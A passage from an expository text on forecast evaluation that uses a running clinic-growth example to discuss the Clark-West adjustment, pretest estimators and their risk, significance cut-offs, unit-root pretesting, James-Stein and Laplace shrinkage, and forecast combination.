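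Giacomini and White also propose a stricter version of equal accuracy, in which nobody could predict from today's information which method will do better next time. If it fails, the forecaster might use the model in some conditions and the baseline in others. *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?* argues that this version cannot hold when the forecaster keeps re-estimating on a moving window. McCracken constructs an exception, a process whose next value lies on average exactly halfway between the two forecasts. Real data will rarely meet that condition, and the simpler version about average accuracy is more useful for a short record.

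Testing even the simpler version takes a lot of data. Giacomini and White's method requires a long series of forecasts, each made from a window of fixed length so that estimation error never fades. In McCracken's simulations, such tests had little power. When the window length differed from the one that made the forecasting methods equally accurate, the test usually detected a difference less than 20% of the time unless there were 1,000 forecasts. One reason is that neighbouring forecasts from a 25-observation window share 24 observations, so their loss differences are correlated.

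The test fails if the forecaster estimates the coefficients once and never updates them, a case that Giacomini and White had thought it covered. Suppose the forecaster uses the clinic's first few years to estimate growth of 5 patients, when the true figure is 2. Every later forecast repeats that error of 3, so a long enough record will show a difference between the two methods even if they are equally accurate on average across all the estimates the forecaster might have obtained. That difference still matters to someone who intends to keep using the figure of 5, because it reflects the accuracy of the forecasts they will get.

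If the forecaster re-estimates the model every year on all the data so far, the model improves over the course of its track record. Suppose the clinic makes ten forecasts, the first using four yearly changes and the last using thirteen. Over those ten years, estimation error adds an average of 4.8 to the model's squared error, while omitting growth adds 4 to the baseline's, so the record tends to favour the baseline. But for the eleventh forecast, which uses fourteen changes, estimation error adds only 2.6, so the model is the better choice.

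*Nested Forecast Model Comparisons* (Clark and McCracken, 2009) gives a general approximation for when the model and the baseline perform equally well. Let λ be the number of forecasts divided by the number of observations available before the first one. If the model has one extra coefficient, the two methods tie over the whole record when the squared signal strength at its start is ln(1 + λ)/λ, and they tie at the end of the record when it is 1/(1 + λ). For λ = 1, these values are 0.69 and 0.5. A model whose squared signal strength falls between them will, on average, have a worse record than the baseline but be the better choice by the end. Ten forecasts are too few to detect this change at the clinic, where the mean loss difference would have a standard error of more than 10, but the possibility is a reason to discount the early failures of a model that is re-estimated as data accumulate.

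### The Clark-West adjustment

Many researchers compare nested models with the adjustment that Clark and West proposed for the larger model's estimation noise. If the extra coefficients are truly zero, this noise pushes the model's forecast away from the baseline's in directions that have nothing to do with the outcome. On average this raises its squared error by the squared gap between the two forecasts. The adjustment therefore removes the squared gap from the model's loss:

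adjusted difference = (outcome − baseline)² − [(outcome − model)² − (baseline − model)²]

where "baseline" and "model" stand for the two forecasts. The forecaster then applies the Diebold-Mariano test to these differences, with the usual one-sided threshold of 1.645.

The correction does what its designers intended. Clark and West ran 48 sets of simulations in which the extra coefficients were zero. In tests at the 10% level, the median rate of false wins for the larger model was below 1% without the adjustment, far less than intended, and about 8% with it. (The normal threshold rests on numerical tables and simulations, and Clark and West stress that they have no formal proof that it always works.)

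But a little algebra shows how much the adjustment forgives. The formula simplifies to

adjusted difference = 2 × (outcome − baseline) × (model − baseline)

which is positive whenever the model's forecast lies on the same side of the baseline's as the outcome does, however badly it overshoots. Suppose that in year six, when the no-change forecast was 114 and the clinic treated 118 patients, a growth model had forecast 130. The baseline's loss is 16 and the model's is 144, so the ordinary loss difference is −128. The squared gap between the forecasts is 256, and adding it back turns the difference into +128. The model missed by three times as much as the baseline and still gained credit.

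With four yearly changes and true growth of 2, the model's expected squared error is 5 higher than the baseline's, so the ordinary difference (baseline minus model) averages −5. The adjusted test adds the squared gap between the two forecasts, which averages 2² + 3² = 13, so the adjusted difference averages +8. In units of sampling variance, the ordinary difference averages θ² − 1 and the adjusted one 2θ², where θ is true growth divided by the standard error of its estimate. The adjusted average is therefore positive whenever true growth isn't zero. With a long enough series of forecasts from a four-year window, the adjusted test would almost certainly favour the growth model, and a manager who followed it would get worse forecasts on average.

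A significant Clark-West result is evidence that the extra predictor contains some information that a weighted average of the two forecasts could use. The unadjusted loss difference shows whether the model itself has forecast better than the baseline, so papers that report the Clark-West test should also report that difference.

### When more data do not settle the choice

At the clinic, more years of data solve the problem. The true growth stays at 2 while its standard error falls, so the signal strength rises with the square root of the number of years and eventually passes 1. Given enough data, a test will detect any fixed effect, and a model that includes the effect will forecast better than one that omits it.

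This makes the problem hard to study with the mathematics of large samples, where estimation error vanishes and the true model always wins. Econometricians get round this by assuming that the effect shrinks as the sample grows, with a coefficient of c/√n for some constant c. They call such a predictor weak, or "local to zero". Its signal strength is

(c/√n) / (σ/√n) = c/σ

which doesn't depend on n. If c equals σ, the methods tie at every sample size, and a 5% test finds the effect 17% of the time whether there are a hundred observations or a million. The data never reveal which side of the break-even point the predictor is on, because the estimate of c is no more precise in a large sample than in a small one.

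Clark and McCracken assume that an effect such as the clinic's growth shrinks as the sample gets larger. This keeps the trade-off between omission and estimation visible in large samples, so that they can calculate thresholds for the sample at hand. They say explicitly in their survey that they don't mean the assumption literally.

Researchers with 5,000 observations look for much weaker effects than those with 50, so some candidate predictors are usually near the break-even point, where a predictor stops being useful for forecasting. This may be true of stock returns. Torous and Valkanov, whose work Clark and McCracken describe, estimated the strength of various common predictors relative to the length of the available data and found that most were very close to that point or past it.

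Choosing the wrong method still adds less error when the record is longer. If the clinic's growth always equalled its standard error, adding a second, useless coefficient would raise the expected squared error by about 3.6 after ten yearly changes and by 0.36 after a hundred. A short record also gives the forecaster less evidence about which method is better.

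## Using the model only after a significance test

Forecasters seldom know which side of the break-even point an effect is on. They often respond by applying the pretest rule to the coefficient itself, keeping it only if it is significant. Giles and Giles (1992), in *Pre-Test Estimation and Testing in Econometrics*, trace research on this practice to a 1944 article by Bancroft and think it is probably the norm in applied economics.

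A significance test on a coefficient is easier to analyse than one on a track record. All the evidence is in one estimate and its standard error, so the average accuracy of using the model only when the test is significant can be calculated from a formula.

### The pretest estimator

Heckman and Pinto (2022), in *The Pre-Test Estimator*, compare three procedures for a regression with two predictors. One always fits both predictors. Another always leaves out the second, which sets its coefficient to zero. The third produces what economists call a pretest estimator. It divides the second coefficient's estimate by its standard error and keeps that predictor only if the ratio exceeds 2 in absolute value.

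To find its risk, measure the coefficient in units of its standard error. The estimate x then varies from sample to sample around the signal strength θ, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1. For a cut-off c,

pretest estimate = x if |x| > c, and 0 otherwise

The risk is the average of (pretest estimate − θ)² over repeated samples. Samples in which the forecaster keeps the estimate contribute (x − θ)². Each sample in which the forecaster drops it contributes θ². Write φ for the normal density, Φ for the probability that a standard normal variable lies below a given value, a for c − θ and b for c + θ. Integration by parts then gives

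risk = [1 − Φ(a) + aφ(a)] + [1 − Φ(b) + bφ(b)] + θ²[Φ(a) + Φ(b) − 1]

The first bracket comes from significant positive estimates, the second from significant negative ones, and the last term from the estimates that fail the test. Setting c to zero gives a risk of 1, the cost of always using the model. As c grows without limit the risk becomes θ², the cost of always using the baseline. Between these extremes the formula gives:

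| Signal strength | Baseline always | Model always | Pretest at 16% (c = 1.41) | Pretest at 5% (c = 1.96) | Pretest at 1% (c = 2.58) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.20 | 1.26 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1.64 | 2.44 | 3.35 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 1.27 | 1.95 | 3.53 |
| 4 | 16 | 1 | 1.04 | 1.21 | 1.95 |

At the clinic, where true growth is 2 patients a year, the standard error of estimated growth falls to 1 after 36 yearly changes, so the signal strength is 2. The unavoidable squared error is 36. The baseline adds 4 to this, the model adds 1, and using the model only when estimated growth is significant at the 5% level adds 2.44.

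### Why the rule does worst in the middle

With a 5% test, the risk is 0.28 when the signal strength is zero, rises to a peak of 2.46 at a signal strength of about 2.2, and then falls towards 1. At the peak, the test detects the effect just under 60% of the time.

Missing a large effect does more damage than missing a small one, but the test rarely misses large effects. At a signal strength of 2, the test misses the effect in 48% of samples, and each miss adds a loss of 4. At 3, each miss adds a loss of 9, but the test misses only 15% of the time, so the average loss from misses across all samples falls from 1.94 to 1.34. At 4, the test misses only 2% of the time, and misses add little to the average loss.

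At a signal strength of 1, the model and the baseline both have a risk of 1, so choosing between them by coin toss would also give a risk of exactly 1. Choosing by significance test raises it to 1.26. The rule keeps an estimate only when it exceeds 1.96 in size, and nearly all such estimates overshoot the true value by at least 0.96. The kept estimates make up 17% of samples and have an average squared error of 2.5. The other 83% each have a squared error of 1, so the overall risk is 0.17 × 2.5 + 0.83 × 1, or about 1.26.

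Between signal strengths of roughly 0.84 and 1.33, the 5% rule is worse than both fixed policies. The baseline beats the rule below that range and the model beats it above, so testing is never the best of the three. Giles and Giles report the same pattern for regressions with any number of coefficients under test. They add that using one part of the sample for the test and the other for estimation doesn't solve the problem, since the final estimate still depends on the chance outcome of a test.

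The pretest rule can still be a good compromise when the forecaster doesn't know the signal strength, even though it is not the best choice at any given strength. Suppose a forecaster screens many candidate effects, some of which are zero and the rest of which have a signal strength of 2. Testing at 5% has a lower average risk than always using the model if more than two-thirds of the effects are zero, and a lower average risk than always using the baseline if fewer than 85% are zero. The pretest rule is therefore the best of the three on average when the share of zero effects is between two-thirds and 85%. Outside that range, the forecaster would do better to use one method for every candidate and skip the tests.

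### Where to put the cut-off

A stricter test lowers the risk when the effect is negligible, but it raises the maximum risk and makes it occur at a larger effect. The maximum is 1.65 for a test at the 16% level, 2.46 at 5% and 3.82 at 1%.

The 16% level comes from the Akaike information criterion, a widely used score that improves as a model fits the data better and worsens with each added coefficient. In a large sample, the criterion selects a model with one extra coefficient when x² is above 2, which means a ratio above 1.41 in size. Chance alone would produce a ratio that large 15.7% of the time. A threshold of 2 makes sense for forecasting because the model forecasts better when θ² is above 1, and x² − 1 is an unbiased estimate of θ², since x² equals θ² + 1 on average. Requiring x² to exceed 2 therefore means using the model whenever its estimated advantage is positive.

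Economists have also tried to derive the best cut-off directly. Most start from regret, the difference between a rule's risk and the risk of whichever fixed policy is better at a given signal strength. The 5% rule's largest regret is 2.46 − 1 = 1.46. Always using the model has a largest regret of 1, which occurs when the effect is zero, so on this measure the conventional test is worse than not testing. The 16% rule does better than either, with a largest regret of 0.65.

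In 1973, Sawa and Hiromatsu looked for the cut-off that minimizes the largest regret. Their answer, as reported by Giles and Giles, was about 1.8 for the squared ratio. The ratio itself must therefore exceed 1.34, which corresponds to a test at roughly the 18% level. In 1976, Brook used a slightly different version of the same criterion and arrived at about 2 for the squared ratio, almost the same as the Akaike cut-off.

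Giles, Lieberman and Giles (1990), in *The Optimal Size of a Preliminary Test of Linear Restrictions*, recalculated Brook's cut-offs and the significance levels they imply. For a single coefficient, the best level is 17% with 120 degrees of freedom (observations minus fitted coefficients), 20% with eight and 24% with four. The cut-off barely changes, but the level rises because luck produces large ratios more often in small samples.

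When one test covers several coefficients, the best cut-off for the average squared ratio stays near 2, but an average is less likely than a single squared ratio to get that high by chance. With 60 degrees of freedom, the recommended significance level is 6.6% for eight coefficients and 1.6% for 24. The conventional 5% is therefore about right for deciding on a block of eight or ten coefficients at once, but much too strict for deciding on one.

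Toyoda and Wallace reached a more radical answer in 1976 by minimising the average regret instead of the largest. With fewer than five coefficients under test, their best cut-off is zero, which means always using the model without testing. They treated every value of the squared signal strength as equally likely, which gives very little weight to the weak effects for which testing is useful. Researchers who test an effect presumably suspect that it is close to zero, and two years later Toyoda and Ohtani built that suspicion into the calculation. The best cut-offs rose, but according to Giles and Giles they still typically did not support the usual 1% and 5% levels.

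All these results assume that the larger model is correct. Giles and colleagues also calculated what happens when it omits relevant influences. These end up in the estimated noise, which makes the ratios too small, so the test misses real effects more often. For one coefficient and 16 degrees of freedom, the best significance level rises from 19% to 30% under moderate misspecification and to 62% under severe misspecification. Forecasters can't measure how much their models omit, so these figures don't provide a usable rule, but they are another reason to avoid very strict tests.

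### Adding a test to a track record

Forecasters who compare track records face a noisier version of the same problem. Kunst (2003), in *Testing for Relative Predictive Accuracy*, simulated it with records of ten forecasts. AR(1) predicted each value from the previous value, and MA(1) predicted it from the previous random shock. The simulated data depended on both the previous value and the previous shock. Kunst generated 1,000 series for each combination of strengths of these two effects, estimated the methods from 100 observations at a time, and applied a two-sided Diebold-Mariano test at the 5% level.

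On this test, AR(1) was significantly better in more than half of the series only when the dependence on the previous value was above 0.9, close to a random walk. The test favoured MA(1) in at most about 40% of series, even under the conditions that suited MA(1) best. Kunst concludes that if all combinations of strengths were equally likely, a researcher would be unable to choose between the methods in 90% of cases.

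When a test is inconclusive this often, the forecaster ends up using whichever method was labelled the baseline, and neither AR(1) nor MA(1) is the obvious baseline. Kunst also disputes the practical argument for caution. In his view, a more sophisticated model costs a professional forecasting institute little, and its directors may even prefer one for the sake of reputation. He concedes that a test's bias towards simplicity may sometimes improve the forecasts.

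Costantini and Kunst examined that possibility with longer records. Their main experiment compared AR(1) with ARMA(1,1), which uses both the previous value and the previous shock and so has one more coefficient to estimate. For every combination of the two coefficients on a grid, they generated 1,000 series of 50 observations and 1,000 of 100. Both methods forecast each value in the second half of the series, using only the data up to that point. Each selection rule then picked a method to forecast the next value. The rules differed greatly in how readily they chose ARMA(1,1):

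| Rule | Roughly equivalent test on the extra coefficient |
|---|---|
| Follow the better record | 15–20% level |
| Akaike criterion on the full series | 16–20% level |
| Better record, plus a test with a bootstrapped threshold | 5% level |
| Better record, plus a Diebold-Mariano test with the normal threshold | Much stricter than 5% |
| Better record, plus a Giacomini-White test | Much stricter than 5% |

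To bootstrap a threshold, the analyst simulates series from the fitted baseline, runs the whole comparison on each, and records how large the test ratio becomes when the baseline is true.

Choosing the forecast with the better track record is already a moderately cautious rule. The larger model must first make up for the noise in its extra coefficient, which puts the rule close to the significance levels that the regret calculations recommend for one coefficient. Requiring a significance test as well makes the rule more cautious still.

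With 50 observations, the bootstrapped test improved forecasts when the extra coefficient was zero or small. It made them worse when the coefficient was large, because it often selected AR(1) even though ARMA(1,1) had the better record and was the right choice. With 100 observations, choosing the model with the better record, without a test, gave better forecasts for most combinations of coefficients. The normal threshold and the Giacomini-White test did considerably worse than the other rules. The Akaike criterion was about as accurate as the bootstrapped test and much faster to compute, so Costantini and Kunst tentatively prefer it.

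Their second experiment is closer to ordinary practice, because in most cases neither method had the right form. They compared ARMA(1,1) with AR(2), which uses the last two values. Two of the 48 cases with 100 observations show what was at stake (the figures are mean squared errors):

| Policy | Data that suit AR(2) | Data that suit ARMA(1,1) |
|---|---|---|
| Always AR(2) | 1.011 | 1.086 |
| Always ARMA(1,1) | 1.345 | 1.006 |
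| Better record | 1.014 | 1.020 |
| Better record, plus test with normal threshold | 1.011 | 1.063 |
| Better record, plus test with bootstrapped threshold | 1.185 | 1.047 |

Following the track record always did nearly as well as the better method. Adding the normal-threshold test reduced the error by 0.003 in the first case and increased it by 0.043 in the second. But AR(2) was usually the better forecaster across all 48 cases, so rules that favoured it did better overall than following the track record alone.

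The bootstrapped test, which had done well in the first experiment, was usually the worst rule in this one, even when AR(2) was exactly right. It led to ARMA(1,1) more often than choosing by the record alone did. This is probably because ARMA(1,1) forecasts so badly on series generated from a fitted AR(2) that most of the simulated ratios are well below zero, which puts the threshold well below zero too. ARMA(1,1) could then pass the test with a worse record than its rival's.

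In a third experiment, with artificial data resembling US output growth, the normal-threshold test made almost no difference to forecast accuracy. With 100 observations, it reduced the number of series for which the forecaster chose the more complicated model from 303 to 58 out of 1,000. This improved the next forecast in 123 series and worsened it in 122.

The fourth used a model of British inflation. Costantini and Kunst write that the test reduced accuracy in every variant, but their table shows the opposite for one-step forecasts. With 200 observations, the mean squared error was 0.191 when the forecast was chosen by the better record alone and 0.183 when the test was added, the same as for always using the simpler model.

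They conclude that adding a test does not systematically improve accuracy. That is fair, but the results also follow the pattern expected from the risk table. With normal thresholds, the test tended to help where the simpler method was more accurate and to hurt where it wasn't. A forecaster benefits from the test only if they have good reason to distrust the model before seeing the record.

### When testing first does improve forecasts

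In one well-known case in economics, a pretest performs well when forecasting series such as national output, which grow over time and wander around their trend. If shocks are permanent, the series is a random walk with growth, and the best forecast adds average growth to the latest value. If shocks fade, the series returns to its trend line, and the best forecast does too. Which of these holds depends on the coefficient ρ, the share of a deviation from trend that survives into the next period. If ρ is 1, shocks never fade, and econometricians say the series has a unit root.

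Diebold and Kilian (1997), in *Unit Root Tests are Useful for Selecting Forecasting Models*, compared three policies. The first always uses the baseline, last value plus average growth, which assumes that ρ is 1. The second always estimates ρ and the trend. The third uses the baseline unless a Dickey-Fuller unit-root test rejects ρ = 1 at the 5% level. They ran 20,000 simulations for every combination of five values of ρ from 0.5 to 1, sample sizes from 25 to 1,000, and horizons from 1 to 100 periods, with growth and noise matched to US output data.

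Testing first beat the baseline for almost every sample size and horizon, and it beat the estimated model over much of the range. Critics had complained that unit-root tests can hardly distinguish a ρ of 0.97 or 0.99 from 1 in samples of realistic size. Diebold and Kilian reply that this shouldn't worry forecasters, because in those cases falsely assuming that ρ is 1 often gives the better forecast. Fixing ρ at 1 avoids two problems with estimating it. In small samples the usual method puts ρ too low, and the error compounds at longer horizons. Occasionally it puts ρ above 1, which makes the forecast explode.

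When ρ is 0.5, the baseline is a poor choice. If the series varies around its trend with variance V, a long-range forecast on the trend line has an error variance of about V. The baseline starts from the latest value and carries forward that value's deviation from the trend, which raises the error variance to about 2V. But the test almost always rejects a unit root when ρ is this low, so the forecaster rarely ends up using the baseline.

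Most of the test's mistakes therefore do little harm. But when ρ was 0.9 or 0.97, with small to moderate samples and long horizons, testing was still clearly less accurate than always using the estimated model. In these cases ρ is far enough below 1 that using the baseline reduces accuracy, but too close to 1 for the test to reliably detect the difference.

This case favours testing so strongly because the estimated model is much worse here than in the risk table. In the table, the model's risk is 1 at every signal strength, but a biased and sometimes explosive estimate can make the risk many times higher in a small sample. A test protects well against such a model because it keeps the forecaster on the baseline until the evidence is strong. The same reasoning could apply to any elaborate model that occasionally produces absurd forecasts.

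Diebold and Kilian's practical advice depends on ρ, whose true value is unknown. For quarterly data, they recommend testing when ρ is at least 0.97 and using the estimated model when it is lower. They argue that estimates of ρ for quarterly economic series are typically above 0.97 and, if anything, too low, so testing is right for nearly all such series that have a trend. Their simulations cover a single series in which only the previous period matters, and they call the results tentative. They also see no reason to think the 5% level is close to the best choice, and suggest that a more lenient test might do better against the estimated model.

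### Intervals that ignore the test

Most forecasters who select a model by testing then report its uncertainty as if they had chosen it in advance. The error can be large. Suppose someone reports the usual 95% interval, x ± 1.96, only when the estimate x is significant. At a signal strength of 2, that interval contains the true value 95% of the time, but this falls to 84% at a signal strength of 1 and 60% at 0.5. If the true effect is zero, the interval never contains it, because every significant estimate is more than 1.96 from zero.

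Leeb and Pötscher showed in *Model Selection and Inference: Facts and Fiction* (2005) that it is impossible in general to work out the correct interval for an estimate that has passed a test. The distribution of a pretest estimator depends on the signal strength, as the coverage figures above illustrate, and the data don't reveal the signal strength precisely enough to determine which distribution applies. No estimate of the distribution is reliable across all possible signal strengths, however large the sample. The same difficulty arises with weak predictors, whose position relative to the break-even point stays uncertain at every sample size.

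If a selection rule's cut-off rises slowly with the sample size, its worst-case risk grows without limit, because the peak of its risk curve rises with the cut-off. This happens even though the rule finds the true model almost every time once the sample is large enough.

One problem with a pretest is that the forecast jumps abruptly at the cut-off. With four yearly changes at the clinic, the standard error of estimated growth is 3 patients and the 5% cut-off is 5.88. The manager forecasts no growth if the estimate is 5.8, but growth of 6 if it is 6.0. Giles and Giles cite Cohen's 1965 proof that some other estimator is at least as accurate as the pretest at every signal strength and more accurate at some. They attribute this to the jump.

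In *Forecast Accuracy after Pretesting with an Application to the Stock Market* (2004), Danilov and Magnus found that forecasters who ignore the selection step can substantially misstate their accuracy. They proposed replacing the cut-off with a continuous weight, which multiplies each estimate by a number between 0 and 1 that rises smoothly with the size of its ratio. Estimates just below and just above the old cut-off then lead to nearly the same forecast. They report that this improved on the usual practice of selecting a model.

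## Shrinking and averaging instead of choosing

A forecaster who replaces the pretest's cut-off with a continuous weight must choose its size. The crudest option is to halve every estimate, and for weak effects even this forecasts better than a significance test.

### Halving one estimate

At the clinic, with four yearly changes on record, leaving out the true growth of 2 patients a year adds 4 to the expected squared error, and estimating it adds 9. The manager could instead add only half the estimated growth to last year's figure. The halved estimate has a variance of 9/4 = 2.25 and is too low by 1 patient on average, which adds 1² = 1. The total is 3.25, less than for leaving growth out or adding the full estimate.

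In units of the standard error, using a fixed fraction w of the estimate has a risk of

w² + (1 − w)²θ²

where θ is the signal strength. For w = ½ this is 0.25 plus a quarter of θ², or 0.25, 0.5, 1.25 and 2.5 at signal strengths of 0, 1, 2 and 3. Halving has a lower risk than the 5% pretest rule up to a signal strength of about 2.8. Between 0.58 and 1.73, halving also beats both always using the model and always using the baseline.

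Halving fails when the effect is strong. At a signal strength of 10 its risk is 25.25, while a test would almost always keep the full estimate and have a risk of 1. Even after a thousand years of records, a manager who halves the estimated growth will forecast about 1 patient too few every year.

The best fraction is θ²/(1 + θ²), which is 0.31 at the clinic, 0.5 at the break-even point and 0.9 at a signal strength of 3. The forecaster doesn't know θ, so the fraction has to depend on the estimate.

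### The Laplace estimator

Magnus (2002), in *Estimation of the mean of a univariate normal distribution with known variance*, proposed a rule that shrinks weak estimates heavily and strong ones only slightly. It starts from a prior, a statement of how plausible each signal strength is before the data arrive. Magnus chose a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away exponentially on both sides. He set its width so that the signal strength is equally likely to lie above or below the break-even point. The forecaster then uses the average signal strength implied by the prior and the data together:

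Laplace estimate = x − c × h(x), with c = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

h(x) = [e^(−cx)Φ(x − c) − e^(cx)Φ(−x − c)] / [e^(−cx)Φ(x − c) + e^(cx)Φ(−x − c)]

Here x is the estimate divided by its standard error, and h(x) rises from 0 towards 1 as x grows. Estimates of 1, 2, 3 and 5 standard errors become 0.62, 1.39, 2.32 and 4.31. The rule never subtracts more than 0.69 standard errors, so its risk can't exceed 1 + 0.69² = 1.48.

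| Signal strength | Halve the estimate | Laplace estimator | Best fixed fraction, if θ were known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 2.50 | 1.30 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 4.25 | 1.44 | 0.94 |

De Luca, Magnus and Peracchi (2025), in *Bayesian Estimation of the Normal Location Model*, explain the difference between the two rules by their priors. A forecaster who always uses the same fraction in effect assumes that signal strengths follow a normal distribution, whose thin tails make a very large effect seem practically impossible, so they discount even overwhelming evidence in proportion to its size. The other rule's prior is a Laplace distribution, which has thicker tails, so the discount levels off as the evidence gets stronger.

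De Luca and colleagues put the Laplace estimator's largest regret at 0.51 relative to the lowest risk in the last column of the table. Its largest regret is 0.48 relative to the better of the two fixed policies, compared with about 0.65 for the best pretest cut-offs. The calculation assumes that the forecaster knows the standard error, but Danilov and Magnus found in *Estimation of the Mean of a Univariate Normal Distribution When the Variance is not Known* that estimating it changes the rule's properties only slightly.

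Shrinking a single estimate makes sense only if the effect is likely to be weak. The Laplace estimator, for example, is worse than the raw estimate whenever the signal strength is above 2. De Luca and colleagues note that no estimator of a single quantity has a lower risk than the raw one at every signal strength.

### James-Stein shrinkage

With three or more quantities to estimate at once, the forecaster no longer has to bet. Suppose there are k independent estimates, each divided by its standard error, and let S be the sum of their squares. James and Stein's rule, published in 1961, multiplies every estimate by the same factor:

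1 − (k − 2)/S

On average, S equals k plus the sum of the squared signal strengths. If S is close to k, the estimates are probably mostly noise and the factor is small. If S is much larger than k, the effects are probably real and the factor is close to 1. A single squared estimate is far too noisy to show how much to shrink, but ten together give a fair indication.

The proof that this works is short. For a normal variable x with mean θ and a standard deviation of 1, the average of (x − θ)f(x) equals the average slope of f(x), for any reasonably smooth function f. Now multiply every estimate by 1 − a/S for some constant a. The total squared error becomes

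Σ(x − θ)² − 2aΣ(x − θ)x/S + a²/S

The first term averages k, the risk of the raw estimates. Applying the rule about slopes to x/S shows that the sum in the second term averages (k − 2) times the average of 1/S. Therefore

total risk = k − [2a(k − 2) − a²] × average of 1/S

When k is 3 or more, the bracket is positive for any a between 0 and 2(k − 2), and it is largest when a = k − 2. Shrinking with any a in that range lowers the total risk whatever the true effects are. When k is 1 or 2, no positive a makes the bracket positive, so this guarantee doesn't hold.

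The improvement can be large. The total risk falls from 10 to 2 for ten useless predictors, and from 10 to 6.2 if all ten have a signal strength of 1.

The factor turns negative when S is below k − 2, which would reverse the sign of every estimate. The positive-part version uses a factor of zero instead, and its total risk is lower than the original's whatever the true values are.

De Luca and Magnus (2021), in *Weak versus strong dominance of shrinkage estimators*, point out that most studies judge these rules by their total risk, which can fall even when an individual estimate gets worse. Suppose nine of ten effects are zero and the tenth has a signal strength of 4. The original rule lowers the total risk from 10 to about 7.2, but raises the risk for the one real effect from 1 to about 2.9, because pooling it with the other nine shrinks its estimate towards zero. A forecaster who cares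 mainly about that effect would do better to leave it out of the pool.

### Pooling to get enough quantities

A forecaster who follows one clinic can often find others like it. Suppose five clinics have estimated growth of 4.5, 1.5, −1.5, 6 and 3 patients a year, each with a standard error of 3. The ratios of estimate to standard error are 1.5, 0.5, −0.5, 2 and 1, so S is 7.75 and the shrinkage factor is 1 − 3/7.75 = 0.61. The first clinic's estimate shrinks from 4.5 to 2.8 and the fourth's from 6 to 3.7. Only the fourth ratio would pass a 5% test, so the pretest rule would forecast growth of 6 at that clinic and no growth at the other four.

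Shrinking towards zero makes sense if the natural baseline is no change. If the clinics probably resemble each other, the forecaster can shrink towards their average of 2.7 instead. S is then the sum of squared deviations from that average. Estimating the average uses up one degree of freedom, so k − 3 replaces k − 2 and the pool needs at least four members. Here the factor is 0.46, so the first clinic's estimated growth becomes 2.7 + 0.46 × 1.8 = 3.5.

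The same method works for people. Suppose ten forecasters have each answered a few questions, and each one's average loss relative to the group has a standard error of 0.3. If they differed only by luck, the variance of their scores would be about 0.09. If the observed variance is 0.15, the method keeps about 53% of each person's distance from the group average. Someone who appears 0.5 better than the group is then probably about 0.27 better.

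This pooling assumes that the estimates are independent. An epidemic that affects the whole district would raise estimated growth at all five clinics, and S would make the common error look like a real effect. A more general version of the formula allows for correlated errors if the forecaster can estimate how strongly they correlate, but that is hard to estimate from a short record.

The pooled series also need to be reasonably alike. Adding 20 unrelated series keeps the guarantee about total error, but if most of the added effects are much stronger than the one of interest, S becomes large and the rule hardly shrinks anything.

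### Averaging two forecasts

At the clinic, the growth model's forecast is the baseline's forecast plus estimated growth, so averaging the two forecasts with equal weights halves the estimated growth. Averaging also works when there is no single coefficient to shrink, as when one forecast comes from an equation and the other from an expert's judgement.

Give the model a weight of w and the baseline 1 − w. If both forecasts are right on average, the expected squared error of the combined forecast is

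w²M + (1 − w)²B + 2w(1 − w)C

where M and B are the mean squared errors of the model and the baseline, and C is the covariance of their errors, which equals their correlation times √(MB). Setting the slope with respect to w to zero gives the best weight on the model:

w = (B − C) / (B + M − 2C)

Bates and Granger introduced this approach in 1969. In the running example, B is 1.0, M is 0.8 and the correlation is 0.84, so C is 0.75. The best weight on the model is 0.84 (the match with the correlation is a coincidence), which gives the combined forecast an expected loss of 0.792. Always using the model has an expected loss of 0.80, so even the best weights would hardly improve on it. With equal weights, the expected loss is 0.826.

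Averaging helps less when the forecasts' errors are correlated. Averaging two equally accurate forecasts halves the squared error if their errors are uncorrelated, but reduces it by only 8% if the correlation is 0.84.

### The four policies compared

In the running example, the model leads in about 74% of records of ten, so picking the leader has an expected loss of 1.0 − 0.2 × 0.74 = 0.85. The model's lead is significant only 16% of the time, so testing before switching has an expected loss of 1.0 − 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.97. The last column of the table reverses the example, giving the baseline a mean squared error of 0.8 and the model 1.0.

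| Policy | Expected loss if the model is better | Expected loss if the baseline is better |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the model | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Equal weights | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Pick the leader | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Test, then switch | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Always use the baseline | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Testing first is nearly the same as always using the baseline. It protects well against a bad model, since a model that is worse than the baseline passes the test only about 1% of the time, but it gives up nearly all the benefit of a good one. Testing beats equal weights only if the forecaster is at least about 86% sure beforehand that the baseline is better.

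In both columns, equal weights have a lower expected loss than picking the leader. Averaging never gets the full benefit of the better method, but picking the leader at this record length means using the worse method a quarter of the time.

A longer record makes picking the leader safer but doesn't improve equal weights. Picking the leader beats equal weights once the better method leads in more than 87% of records, which takes about 33 forecasts. When the model is better, the pretest rule takes about 190 forecasts to overtake equal weights. Few people with annual forecasts will ever have a record of either length.

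These figures depend on the size of the model's advantage. If the two methods were equally accurate, no amount of data would make picking the leader better than averaging. If the model's error were half the baseline's, a much shorter record would be enough.

### Why estimated weights often do worse than equal ones

Estimating weights from the record often makes the combined forecast worse than using equal weights, even though equal weights aren't the best possible ones. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle.

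The running example shows why. A forecaster can estimate the best weight by regressing the baseline's past errors on the difference between the two methods' errors. With ten forecasts, the estimated weight has a standard error of 0.58. The true value is 0.84, so estimates below 0.3 or above 1.4 are common. The expected loss is

0.792 × (1 + 1/(n − 2))

for a record of n forecasts, or 0.89 for ten. Using equal weights instead of the best ones costs 0.034, while estimating the weights costs 0.099. Estimated weights become better than equal ones only at 26 forecasts.

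Most of the extra loss from estimating the weights comes from estimates below 0 or above 1, which give one of the methods a negative weight. Replacing negative weights with 0 and weights above 1 with 1 is worthwhile because it lowers the expected loss to about 0.83, but this is practically the same as the loss with equal weights, which require no estimation.

Smith and Wallis argued in 2009 that the puzzle arises because the error in estimating the weights outweighs the small gain from getting them right. They recommended ignoring the covariance when estimating weights, which makes each method's weight inversely proportional to its mean squared error. In the running example, the true errors would give the model a weight of 0.56, close to one half. Claeskens, Magnus, Vasnev and Wang added in 2016 that the usual formula for the best weight treats the weights as fixed. Once the forecaster estimates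 them, the combination can be biased even if both forecasts are unbiased, and it is not guaranteed to beat equal weights or even the original forecasts.

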